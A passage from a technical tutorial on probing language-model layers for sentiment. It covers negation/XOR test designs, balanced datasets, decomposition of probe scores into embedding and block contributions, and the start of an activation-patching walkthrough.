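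Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments support this reply. They measured how much more information about a word's part of speech a probe could get from BERT than from a vector that depended only on the word. In theory this gain can't be negative, because BERT's vector for a word in context also identifies the word. In practice, the estimate was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. Since BERT can't have contained less information in the other six, it must have been harder for the probes to extract, even though Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe available. For grammatical relations, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a formal definition of ease of extraction, which Hewitt and colleagues set out to provide a year later.

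For this reason, the two papers also differ on subtraction. Subtracting the baseline gives the same answer as conditioning on it when the measure is mutual information, because the later layer contains all the information in the baseline. The answers can differ with a linear probe, because a later layer may still determine which word occurred even if a linear probe can't recover the word from it.

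This reply, however, gives up the idea that a layer contains some definite amount of sentiment. A conditional gain of 0.17 bits depends on the combination of ELMo's first layer, mean pooling and linear probes, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which family of probes is the right one. A more powerful probe can shrink the gain over layer 0. In the extreme case, a probe that reads all the layer-0 vectors in order and has enough blocks of its own could recompute whatever is in layer 15, and the gain would disappear. Following Pimentel and colleagues' advice to pick the best probe would therefore tend to erase the difference that a depth curve is supposed to show.

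A flat depth curve also doesn't prove that the layers have done nothing to work out the sentiment. They may have put it in a form that the next block can use but a linear probe misses. The block reads the residual stream through attention and an MLP, which can respond to combinations that no linear classifier could separate.

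## Writing test sentences whose words do not give away the sentiment

No later layer can improve on a perfect layer-0 score, so a researcher who wants to see what the blocks contribute needs sentences on which a linear probe at layer 0 has to fail. The simplest way to write such sentences is to use negation.

### Why word scores can't handle negation

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
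| The film was … wonderful | Positive | Negative |
| The film was … terrible | Negative | Positive |

A sentence in this table is negative if it contains either a negative adjective or "not", and positive if it contains both or neither. This relation is called *exclusive or* (XOR).

Suppose a classifier gives each token a score and calls a sentence positive when the total is above zero. Let w and t be the scores of "wonderful" and "terrible", g the score of "not", and r the total for everything else, including any constant. To get all four sentences right, the scores would have to meet these conditions:

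1. Without "not", r + w > 0 and r + t < 0, so w > t.
2. With "not", r + g + w < 0 and r + g + t > 0, so t > w.
3. These can't both be true, so no choice of scores works.

Mean pooling divides the total by the number of tokens, and "not" adds a token, but the proof survives. The probe's logit is b + (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ, and multiplying it by n doesn't change its sign:

n × logit = nb + Σⱼ sⱼ = Σⱼ (sⱼ + b)

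The predicted label therefore still depends on a plain sum of token scores, each shifted by b. The same three lines apply even if the tokeniser splits one adjective into more pieces than the other. In a model that adds position vectors, the two adjectives also need the same number of tokens.

The proof doesn't cover models with n-gram embeddings, whose tables can have an entry for "not wonderful". It also doesn't cover probes with a hidden layer. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) gives XOR as a classic example of a function that a single linear unit can't represent but a network with one hidden layer can. A probe with a hidden layer could combine the adjective and "not" even if the language model hadn't, so the probe for this test has to be linear.

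### Why the probe scores 50% and not 75%

A linear rule can get at most three of the four sentences right. If it scores "wonderful" as 1, "terrible" as −1, "not" as −2 and every other word as 0, it misclassifies only "not terrible". So its best possible accuracy on this design is 75%, although a fitted layer-0 probe usually scores about 50%.

The difference arises because logistic regression minimises the average number of bits needed to encode the correct labels, and a confident mistake adds many bits. The scores above give "not terrible" a total of −3, and this one error raises the average to 1.44 bits per sentence. Scoring every word 0 gives an average of only 1 bit. If the four kinds of sentence are equally common and equally long, any change from those zero scores that reduces the bits for one sentence adds at least as many for another, so the fitted probe does no better than a coin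 flip.

With mean pooling, the balance is slightly off because the adjective makes up a larger share of the shorter sentence. The probe then tends to predict the adjective's polarity, so it gets the plain sentences right and the negated ones wrong. Overall accuracy is still 50%, but this is the average of 100% on the plain sentences and 0% on the negated ones, so it helps to report accuracy separately for each of the four cells.

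Unequal cells remove this protection. In ordinary writing, "not terrible" is probably rarer than the other three. If a test set had 30 sentences in each of the other cells and 10 with "not terrible", the rule above would score 90%. Even with equal cells, a linear support vector machine with no penalty on its weights could score anywhere between 50% and 75%, because the rule that gets three cells right has exactly the same training loss as scoring every word 0.

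A layer-0 probe can also score well below 50%. Suppose "wonderful" occurs in four plain and four negated prompts, and a random split puts three plain prompts and one negated prompt in the training set. The probe learns that "wonderful" is positive, but three of the four test prompts are negated. In reply to a comment on the 2024 forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, its author, Marks, gave this kind of explanation for why some of the post's probes did worse than guessing. The post used about 3,000 statements about cities, and if more of the true statements about India were in the training set, more of the false ones were left for the test. Keeping all prompts with the same adjective on one side of the split prevents this problem.

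### Leung's negation experiment

Leung used this design for a second experiment on Gemma 3 1B, with 192 training prompts, 64 test prompts and the same mean-pooled linear probe as for plain adjectives. These were the accuracies:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.000 |

Accuracy stayed at the ceiling after layer 8, and a probe trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance at every layer. The 0.500 at layer 0 is expected if every plain prompt in the test set has a negated partner and "not" barely changes the probe's output, because the probe then gives both prompts the same label and gets exactly one of each pair right.

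Leung compares the curve with 50%, but 75% matters too, because a linear rule could score up to 75% on a layer that represented polarity and negation separately, without combining them. The scores at layers 1 to 4 are therefore ambiguous. The score of 0.88 at layer 5 means 56 correct answers, which would be unlikely for a rule with a true accuracy of 75%. At layer 6, with 62 correct, the vectors almost certainly contain some combination of polarity and negation.

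The curve shows the first layer at which this particular probe can read the combination. The model may form it earlier, and the curve doesn't identify the attention heads or MLPs responsible, so Leung avoids claiming that the model "computes negation at layer 8". Because accuracy reaches 100%, it also can't show whether later layers separate the classes by a wider margin. And if "not" always comes directly before the adjective, an attention head that attends one token back would be enough to solve the task.

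The layer at which the curve reaches its ceiling can also depend on how strongly the probe penalises large weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a toy network from which a linear probe can read both a basic feature and its XOR with another feature. The readout weights for the XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall as those for the basic feature, so a probe with a strong penalty may miss an XOR that is already there.

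### When untrained layers make XOR readable

A shuffled-label control can't show that Gemma 3 1B learned to combine the two words, because a probe trained on shuffled labels would also stay near chance on an untrained network.

It takes very little to make an XOR readable. Write p for the adjective's polarity (1 or −1) and q for negation (−1 if the sentence contains "not", otherwise 1). Many MLPs use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of them are enough:

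ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(−p − q)

This equals 2 when p and q match, as in "wonderful" and "not terrible", and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe can read the sentiment from the two outputs. A wide layer with random weights won't contain exactly these units, but it will contain many similar ones. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) proves that a nonlinear layer with random weights makes two linear subspaces linearly separable with high probability. Its examples include XOR data, whose two classes lie on two crossing lines. It also describes similar earlier results for random ReLU networks.

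The experiments are less clear-cut. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of the city statements, half of which contained "not", and read LLaMA-2-13B's vector at the final full stop. A linear probe on layer 14 detected with near-perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, a combination the model has no obvious reason to compute. When Marks shuffled the weights within each parameter matrix, accuracy fell to at most 75%, which a linear probe can reach from the two features separately. This suggests that training matters, but the shuffle also scrambled the embedding table, so it isn't the random-block null.

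A commenter's simulation suggests that the result might depend on the embeddings. The commenter passed artificial vectors through ten random MLPs, and an XOR became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Trained embeddings could well be redundant in this way, since a word's polarity may affect many dimensions. Other comments describe weaker effects in trained models. One person could read a name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews with over 90% accuracy each in an unnamed model, but their XOR with at most 75%. These are quick checks by forum users, and they don't settle how a random-block null would behave on negated adjectives, so anyone using this design should run one.

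Marks's result suggests fitting a probe to a meaningless XOR in the same prompts as a further control. If half of the prompts say "film" and half say "movie", for example, the label could be adjective polarity XOR "movie". If this label becomes readable at the same layer as negated sentiment, the curve reflects the model's general tendency to mix features and is weak evidence of how it handles "not".

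### Same words, different meaning

A stricter design uses pairs of sentences with identical words and opposite labels, such as "The film was good, not bad" and "The film was bad, not good". At layer 0, their mean-pooled vectors are the same, so any classifier, linear or not, must get exactly one of them right. In both sentences, though, the first adjective matches the label. Adding "The film was not bad but good" and "The film was not good but bad" fixes this.

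Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues applied the same idea to negation on a larger scale in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (2018). They generated sentences with two verbs and one "not", such as "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping", and trained a classifier to tell from the sentence's vector whether a given verb was negated. They put a varying number of adverbs between "not" and its verb, and used adverbs in the test set that were missing from training, so that looking one token back from the verb would not be enough.

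As a check, Ettinger and colleagues also ran averaged word vectors through the same test. These scored 50.9%, so the words alone gave almost nothing away. The sentence encoders of the time scored between 74.7% and 99.0%, but the researchers suspect that these models simply linked "not" to the next verb. On a harder question, who did what to whom, the best model reached only 63.7%. The check is worth copying because natural text can leak information in unexpected ways. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, averaged word vectors identified the order of two words with 70% accuracy, because some orders are more common than others.

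Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, compared the similarity of two phrases' vectors with human similarity ratings in five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and controlled for shared words. On all 3,345 pairs, the similarity of averaged vectors correlated fairly well with the ratings. On the 410 pairs whose phrases contain the same words in swapped order, such as "law school" and "school law", the correlation often fell to around zero. The similarity of two averages mostly reflects the words the phrases share, so this drop doesn't prove that the models had lost information about word order. A trained probe might still find the difference in a direction that barely affects the overall similarity.

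More recent models have the same problem. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* compares a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that reuses most of its words but changes the meaning. A layer passes if its vectors for the sentence and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor's. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, word overlap caused errors at all depths, though fewer in the later layers. Models trained to measure similarity did almost perfectly when the distractor changed a name, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute or a relation. A sentiment experiment that measures similarity between vectors instead of training a probe is therefore likely to pick up shared words, even at late layers.

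### Sentiment without sentiment words

Testing negation covers only a small part of how sentences express opinions. *Distilling Fine-grained Sentiment Understanding from Large Language Models* (2024) describes *implicit sentiment* as sentiment expressed without clear sentiment words, so the reader has to infer it from facts, comparisons or metaphors. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a remark about missing an old laptop's backlit keys, which implies a complaint about the new laptop.

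Removing the sentiment words is not enough to make layer 0 fail, because "refund" and "queue" still occur mostly in complaints. The researcher also has to balance the remaining words, and the XOR layout works here too. It also suits adjectives whose polarity depends on what they describe:

| What determines the label | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The battery lasted ten hours | The queue lasted ten hours | The battery lasted ten minutes | The queue lasted ten minutes |
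| Subject of the adjective | The plot was unpredictable | The steering was unpredictable | The plot was predictable | The steering was predictable |

In both rows, each word that varies occurs once in a positive sentence and once in a negative one, so the proof for "not" applies unchanged.

Such sentences are hard to write in large numbers, and people may disagree about the labels. For example, some readers would hardly call "The steering was predictable" praise. The model may also fail to understand the sentences. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026) notes that early large language models generally did poorly on implicit sentiment. If the probe's accuracy stays at chance at every depth, the model may be too weak to work out the sentiment, or it may store the answer in a form the probe can't read. Asking the model directly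 for the sentiment of each sentence helps to tell these cases apart.

Sarcasm can express a negative opinion in positive words, but sarcastic test sentences are hard to balance because people use sarcastic criticism as praise less often than they use sarcastic praise as criticism. If the data contains no sarcastic criticism meant as praise, only three of the four XOR cells remain, and a linear rule can get all three right by giving a strongly negative score to whatever marks the sarcasm. Written sarcasm often has such markers, including quotation marks around a word of praise.

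### Edited reviews and word-only scores

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to flip the sentiment of about 2,500 IMDb reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and the rating from 3 to 8 out of 10. Another made praise sarcastic by adding "who are they kidding?"

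The table below shows how well two classifiers did on original and revised reviews. The support vector machine (SVM) used only TF-IDF word counts, while BERT's own weights were trained on the task.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
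| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

Words still reveal the sentiment of a revised review, despite the drop from 80% to 51% in the top row. The same kind of classifier scored 87.3% on revised reviews when it was trained on both types. The editors had mostly swapped one sentiment word for another, removing "bad" and "worst" and inserting "great" and "amazing". The classifier trained only on original reviews had learned to rely on words such as "horror" and "romantic", which the editors left alone.

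Edited reviews are good for checking whether a probe is detecting genre or topic instead of sentiment, but a layer-0 probe can still score well on them. To test composition, the researcher would have to keep only the pairs in which the edit left the sentiment words in place. The set should also include both positive reviews edited to be negative and negative reviews edited to be positive. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT distinguished original from revised reviews with 77.3% accuracy, so if all the negative reviews were edits, a probe could detect the editing instead of the sentiment.

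The bottom row also shows why standard review sets rarely separate word reading from composition. A classifier trained only on the word counts of 19,000 reviews correctly labeled 87.8% of 488 original IMDb test reviews, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The Llama probes in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* reached peak accuracies between 90% and 96% on IMDb, depending on the model and the readout. The two studies used different subsets of IMDb, so the gap is only approximate, but the probes needed more than words for at most a small share of reviews.

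If a word-only classifier scores 88% and a probe scores 94% on the same 100 reviews, only the 12 reviews that the word-only classifier gets wrong can show that the probe does something different. Since the probe makes only six mistakes, it must get at least six of those 12 right. Its accuracy on those 12 is more informative than another overall score, though some of them may just be mislabeled. The word-only score from IMDb doesn't carry over to SST-2, whose texts are single sentences with far fewer words to count, so an experiment on SST-2 needs its own word-only score.

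### A checklist for a balanced set

1. Put the same number of sentences in all four cells, separately in the training and test sets. Use every adjective both with and without "not".
2. Keep all sentences with the same adjective, including related forms such as "wonderfully", on the same side of the split.
3. Match the sentence lengths. "The film was truly wonderful" is as long as "The film was not wonderful" if the tokeniser treats "truly" and "not" as one token each.
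4. Vary the distance between "not" and the adjective, and use some of the intervening words only in the test set.
5. Have several people label the sentences without seeing the intended answers, and drop any on which they disagree. "Not terrible" is faint praise at best.
6. Check that the model itself can state the sentiment of the sentences.
7. Run a bag-of-words classifier and a linear layer-0 probe before looking at any later layer. If either beats 50% by more than luck allows, look for a word or a length difference that gives the label away and fix the sentences.
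8. Report accuracy for each cell, and compare later layers with 75% as well as 50%.
9. Fit the same probe to a random-block null and to a meaningless XOR.

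## Tracing a later layer's sentiment score back to the words

A linear probe that classifies negated sentences correctly at layer 15 must use more than the embeddings, but much of its score may still come from them. The residual stream carries each token's embedding forward, so the embedding of "wonderful" can still raise the score at layer 15, alongside whatever the blocks have added. Because the stream is a sum and the probe is linear, a researcher can split the score into one contribution from each term in the sum.

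### One contribution per term

At a given position, the vector at layer L is

x_L = e + Σₗ (aₗ + mₗ)

where e is the embedding, with any position vector included, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP in block l, for l from 1 to L. Applying the probe's weights to both sides gives

w·x_L + b = w·e + Σₗ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b

This example uses an invented model with two blocks and two dimensions, and a probe with w = (2, 1) and b = 0. The table shows the vector at "wonderful" as it moves through the model in each of two sentences.

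| Term | "The film was wonderful" | Contribution | "The film was not wonderful" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 1) | 7 | (3, 1) | 7 |
| Attention, block 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | (−1, 0) | −2 |
| MLP, block 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Attention, block 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | (−2, −1) | −5 |
| MLP, block 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | (−2, −1) | −5 |
| Sum | (5, 1) | 11 | (−1, −2) | −4 |

The embedding contributes 7 to both scores. In the second sentence, the blocks' negative contribution outweighs that 7, which is still part of the total of −4. The embedding supplies 64% of the first sentence's score, but a percentage isn't meaningful for the second, where the contribution is positive and the total is negative, so it is better to report the contributions themselves.

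A term can also add the same large amount to every text's score without helping to separate the classes. To remove such constants, the researcher can subtract each term's average contribution on negative texts from its average on positive texts. These differences add up to the gap between the two classes' average scores.

With mean pooling, the embedding's contribution is the average of w·E[token] over the text, which is a bag-of-words score. But w comes from the layer-15 probe, and training a probe at layer 0 might produce quite different weights. If the embedding contribution is small, the embeddings may still encode polarity in a direction that the layer-15 probe doesn't use.

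A last-token probe needs one more step, because the embedding at that position may belong to a full stop. Any effect of "wonderful" has to arrive through attention. A head's output at position t is a weighted sum over earlier positions s,

Σₛ Aₜₛ M x̂ₛ

where Aₜₛ is the attention weight, M is the head's linear transformation and x̂ₛ is the normalised stream at position s. If the head gives "wonderful" a weight of 0.6 and the probe's score for the transformed embedding is 5, the word contributes 3 by this route. The calculation takes the attention weights as given, even though "not" may have influenced where the head attends.

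### Normalisation and cancellation

If the probe reads normalised vectors, the score is no longer a plain sum. A common method divides the vector by its root mean square, r, which depends on all the terms. The researcher can restore the sum by holding r fixed at its value for that text and dividing every contribution by it.

In the invented example, r is 3.61 for the first sentence and 1.58 for the second. The embedding is the same in both, but its contribution is 1.94 in the first and 4.43 in the second because the whole vector is shorter in the second.

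Because r is held fixed, a term's contribution doesn't predict how the score would change if the term were removed. In the first sentence, the embedding contributes 1.94 to the normalised score of 3.05. Deleting it leaves the vector (2, 0), whose normalised score is 2.83, so the score falls by only 0.22. Contributions are harder to trace in models like BERT, which normalise the stream itself after every attention layer and MLP, because each normalisation rescales the embedding's contribution again.

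Later layers can also cancel the embedding's contribution. Suppose the embedding contributes +7 along the probe's direction, a head in block 9 adds −7, and an MLP in block 12 adds +7 after attention has brought in the rest of the sentence. The embedding's term in the sum is still +7, but the polarity in the final vector comes from block 12. One warning sign is a later term that falls whenever the embedding's term rises, so it helps to plot the two against each other across many texts.

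There is some evidence that models clean up in this way. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that the last layers remove features no longer needed for the prediction. They base this partly on the finding that neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens become more common near the end. They also found that MLP outputs grow with depth in all eleven models they measured, so the embedding makes up a shrinking part of the vector. The embedding can still make up a large part of a probe's score if the growth is mostly in directions other than the probe's.

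### The first MLP as a second word lookup

The embedding term leaves out some information that depends only on the word. Lad and colleagues call the first layer "an extension of the embedding", because deleting it ruined the model's predictions while deleting a middle layer did little harm.

The description is almost literally true of Pythia, whose attention and MLP in each block run in parallel on the same input. The first MLP therefore sees only the current token's embedding, and its output is

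m₁ = MLP₁(norm(E[token]))

This is the same in every sentence, so a researcher could compute it once for each token and store the results as a second embedding table. In GPT-2, however, the first MLP's output depends partly on context because the MLP runs after the first attention layer.

Words that the tokeniser splits are harder to trace, because even their basic meaning has to pass through attention. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this in Llama 2 7B by splitting words that normally have a single token. Near the end of the model, they compared the vector at the last fragment with the vector for the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

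Since the two words share their last fragment, attention has to supply whatever distinguishes them. Busigin and Pinter found that copying the second block's attention output from the successful word to the failed one in such pairs closed 53% of the gap. In pairs that share their first fragment instead, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap and copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention brings in the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the last one. An earlier study, *From Tokens to Words* (2024), found that models draw word representations from their MLPs before those representations appear in the residual stream.

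Across twelve models, this assembly took one to five layers in those with rotary embeddings and five to ten in those with learned position vectors. Some of what early attention layers and MLPs contribute for a split word like "lacklustre" may therefore be lexical sentiment. Counting only the embedding as "words" and everything else as "context" would overstate how much the model has composed.

One way around this is to run each token through the model alone. Write u_L(token) for the layer-L vector when the token directly follows the start-of-text marker. The score at any occurrence then splits into two parts:

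w·x_L = w·u_L(token) + w·(x_L − u_L(token))

The first part includes the embedding, the first MLP and anything later layers do with the word by itself. The second part is the effect of context.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, used such vectors to improve sparse autoencoders. They added a table with one vector per token, initialised it with the token-alone vectors and let training adjust it. The autoencoder had to reconstruct only what the table missed. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, it needed about 25% fewer active components than an ordinary autoencoder to reach the same quality.

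They also tested three layers of Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 blocks, by replacing the model's vectors with the reconstructions and measuring how much the prediction loss rose.

| Layer | Without the token table | With the token table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The table removed about 41% of the extra loss at layer 12 and 22% at layer 20, so a per-token vector still helped deep in the model, though by a smaller share than in the middle. Dooms and Wilhelm call these autoencoders undertrained, so the exact figures could change with more training.

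### How much of the score depends on the word

Running a token alone after a start marker gives the model an unusual input, which it may process oddly. A second method is to collect the probe's scores at many occurrences of each token in ordinary text and measure how much of the variance in those scores token identity explains. This captures the word's influence whether it comes from the embedding, the first MLP or a later layer.

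Write s_vi for the score at occurrence i of token v, s̄_v for that token's average, s̄ for the overall average and n_v for the number of occurrences. The share is

share = Σᵥ n_v (s̄_v − s̄)² / Σᵥ Σᵢ (s_vi − s̄)²

At layer 0, without position vectors, a token always has the same score and the share is exactly 1. It is close to 0 if the score depends only on context. Here are invented scores from a later layer:

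| Token | Scores at four occurrences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 6, 5, 5, 0 | 4 |
| terrible | −6, −5, −5, 0 | −4 |
| film | 2, −2, 1, −1 | 0 |

The overall average is 0, and the squared scores add up to 182. The token averages account for 4 × (16 + 16 + 0) = 128 of that, or 70%. The rest comes from differences between occurrences of the same token, such as the score of 0 for a negated "wonderful".

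Small samples inflate this number, because a token's average partly fits noise. With K tokens and N occurrences, completely random scores would give an expected share of (K − 1)/(N − 1), which is 18% here. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom corrects for this:

adjusted share = 1 − (54/9) / (182/11) ≈ 64%

where 54 is the part that token identity doesn't explain. With more data, it is simpler to compute each token's average on one set of texts and measure how well it predicts the scores in another. For split words, the researcher should group by the whole word and read the score at its last fragment.

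Word averages also provide a direct test for a mean-pooled probe. The test replaces each token's score with that token's average score in other texts, then pools the scores and classifies the text as usual. If accuracy barely changes, the probe's success doesn't depend on differences between occurrences of the same word.

#### Separating a word from its usual company

In natural text, neither version separates a word's effect on the score from the effect of its usual context. "Wonderful" mostly occurs in positive reviews, so a probe that responded only to the rest of the review would still give "wonderful" a high average score.

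The balanced sentences with "not" break this link, since each adjective occurs equally often in positive and negative sentences. They also allow a finer split. Suppose a probe gives these average scores at the adjective:

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 5 | −3 |
| terrible | −5 | 3 |

"Wonderful" averages 1 and "terrible" averages −1, so the adjective alone accounts for 6% of the total sum of squares (4 of 68). Sentences with and without "not" both average 0, so negation alone accounts for none of it. The remaining 94% is the *interaction*, the part that depends on the combination of the two words. At layer 0, the adjective's share would be 100% because "not" can't affect the vector there.

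A probe trained on balanced sentences has learned to ignore the adjective's own polarity, so its small adjective share is weak evidence of how other sentiment probes work. Training the probe on ordinary reviews and then using it to score the balanced sentences is more informative. If the adjective's share is still large, the probe was relying on word polarity.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) applies the same idea to whole vectors. It regresses the residual stream at each layer on the current token, the task and the model's output logits. In later layers, the logits absorbed what the token and the task had explained. When factors overlap, the share attributed to each depends on which others are in the regression.

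### Why a 5% figure doesn't settle the matter

An older result seems to suggest that the word's share should be tiny. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, reported that a static vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors, on average, in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The measure stacks all the vectors for one word into a matrix and computes

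MEV = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

where the σᵢ are the matrix's singular values and σ₁ is the largest. Ethayarajh then subtracted the same quantity for randomly chosen words, because vectors in these models tend to point in similar directions whatever the word. Before this correction, the average for GPT-2 was around 30% in layers 2 to 11.

MEV differs from the token-identity share because it is computed one word at a time and doesn't measure how far apart different words are. The vectors for "wonderful" could vary in hundreds of directions yet all stay on the positive side of a sentiment probe. MEV would then be low even though the word's share of the probe score was high.

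The 5% figure is also odd. In ELMo's input layer, a word has the same vector in every sentence, so the formula should give exactly 1. A value under 5% there would make sense only if the calculation first subtracted the word's average vector, which is the static part. Either the claim doesn't cover the input layer, or the measure describes how the variation around a word's average is spread out, not how large the average is.

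In the same study, Ethayarajh found that "the", "of" and "to" had some of the most context-dependent vectors, so these words may contribute a good deal of contextual information to a mean-pooled probe. Ethayarajh also built one static vector per word from its contextual vectors. The vectors from BERT's first layer outperformed GloVe on seven of the nine word-level benchmarks, and those from lower layers generally did better than those from upper layers.

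### How long the word stays readable

If a linear probe can still identify the word at layer 15, the word's polarity is probably available there too. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) used probes to predict a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", from the vector at the word's last fragment. They tested 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and six languages.

Linear probes for English started at 80% to 100% accuracy and declined with depth. Accuracy fell most in BERT-style models and least in decoders with more than 5 billion parameters. Averaged over models, accuracy for Turkish fell from 95% to 25%, while accuracy for Russian and Chinese stayed at 60% to 80% in later layers. Much of the remaining error came from rare words.

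Selectivity was close to zero throughout, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that the probes relied on surface correlations. Here the question is whether the word form is still recognisable, and a probe that recognises it will also do well on the control task, so low selectivity is not a weakness.

Separate probes on the outputs of attention heads had accuracies of about 20% to 40% in the middle layers, compared with 60% to 90% for the residual stream. One would expect this gap if the stream carries the word forward and attention mainly brings in other information.

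*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* uses a probe to predict the exact token instead of the base form. The probe applies a linear transformation to a vector and picks the token whose input embedding is most similar to the result. The paper reports that the probe's accuracy dips at 40% to 60% of the model's depth. In a 26-block model like Gemma 3 1B, that would be roughly layers 10 to 16, although the paper doesn't report results for that model.

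The paper's triplet test is evidence against reading a dip like this as a shift from words to meaning in the middle layers. In one triplet, a motorcycle is parked inside a building, the paraphrase says the building contains the motorcycle, and the distractor changes "inside" to "outside". Models most often confused shared words with shared meaning at around the depth where the token was hardest to identify. They also did worse there on several standard tests of sentence meaning.

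So a vector's exact token can become harder to identify while the vector's geometry still reflects the words in the text. Similarly, a layer might blur the difference between "wonderful" and "superb" but keep their shared polarity. A token-identity probe would then become less accurate, but a word-based sentiment probe would not. Identity probes can show that word information is available, but we need the variance share to tell whether a particular sentiment probe uses it.

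### Tracing a sentiment probe in Gemma 2 2B

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt to trace a sentiment probe's score. Splitting the score by layer shows which MLP contributed but not what it responded to, so they replaced the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that imitates their outputs using sparse features. Each feature responds to the stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. People can try to name what a feature detects by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

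Palit and colleagues' method, *Concept-Targeted Attribution*, traces the probe score w·x back through these features, whereas similar methods usually trace the probability of the next token. It holds the attention weights, normalisation factors and MLP non-linearities at their values for the given prompt, so that everything between a feature and the probe is linear.

Their sentiment probe was the difference between the average positive and average negative last-token vectors, computed on film-review sentences from SST-2. They chose layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B, where the probe had an accuracy of 80.1%. Among layers close to the best accuracy, they looked for the steepest rise in the average score of positive texts. They didn't just take the most accurate layer because a later layer may only be retaining what an earlier one encoded. Their criterion can also mislead, because scores can rise when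 the vectors get longer with depth.

To find out what drives the score, they recorded which features appeared in the graphs for 100 prompts and used them to predict how confidently the probe classified each prompt. The features that correlated most with the score (ρ = 0.54) were mainly in layers 0 to 10, counting the first block as layer 0.

The most informative one came from the first block and appeared in 87 of the 100 prompts. It was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so Palit and colleagues concluded that it detects the domain of the prompt, the language of film reviews, and not its polarity. Two others were closer to sentiment:

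- A feature in layer 6 responded to positive superlatives, but also to the same words in proper names.
- A feature in layer 7 responded to expressions of surprise, regret and suspicion, and leaned negative.

The first of these results needs some caution because its effect was estimated with only 13 prompts that lacked the domain feature. All the prompts were film reviews, so it is unclear what a film-review detector would be distinguishing. The label is also uncertain, since the paper's analysis of toxicity describes the same feature as a detector of expletives and slurs.

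The features predicted little. The regression's R² peaked at 0.23 at layer 10 and was 0.08 at layer 21. Palit and colleagues suggest this is because polarity in film reviews depends on metaphor and negation across the whole sentence, which a list of individual features can't capture. They may be right, but the regression's design could also explain the low R². It recorded only whether a feature was present, not how active it was, and it had 100 prompts for 100 features. Under those conditions, R² could have been low even if the probe simply added up word polarities. Computing the words' share of the probe's score, or comparing that score with a bag-of-words score, would help decide between the two explanations.

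The features in the graphs affect the probe's score, even if their presence predicts it poorly. Removing about 200 features that appeared only in the probe's graph moved the average sentiment score from 28.3 to −12.1 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing about 390 features that appeared only in the next-token graph changed that token every time but barely moved the sentiment score, to 28.7. Some of this contrast is expected, because the researchers sorted the features by which of the two outcomes they contributed to.

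A traced score is also less informative when the probe is poor. In Llama 3.2 1B, the sentiment probe was only 63.0% accurate, which Palit and colleagues attribute to weaker encoding of sentiment in a small model. Yet last-token probes in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* reached 93.5% on SST-2 with the instruction-tuned version of that model. Instruction tuning might explain part of the difference, but more likely the 63% probe used a poor direction or layer. If so, tracing its score would reveal little about how the model represents sentiment.

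## Testing whether the model uses the word-level signal

Palit and colleagues' experiment showed that a probe's average score can change sign without any change in the most likely next token. Finding out what the output depends on requires changing the internal state and running the rest of the model.

### Patching and ablation on one pair of reviews

Take two prompts that differ in one word:

- The film was wonderful. Overall, it was very
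- The film was terrible. Overall, it was very

A common way to score the output is the *logit difference*, here the model's logit for "good" as the next token minus its logit for "bad". Suppose it is 4 for the first prompt and −4 for the second. Activation patching then works like this:

1. Run the model on the "wonderful" prompt and save its internal vectors.
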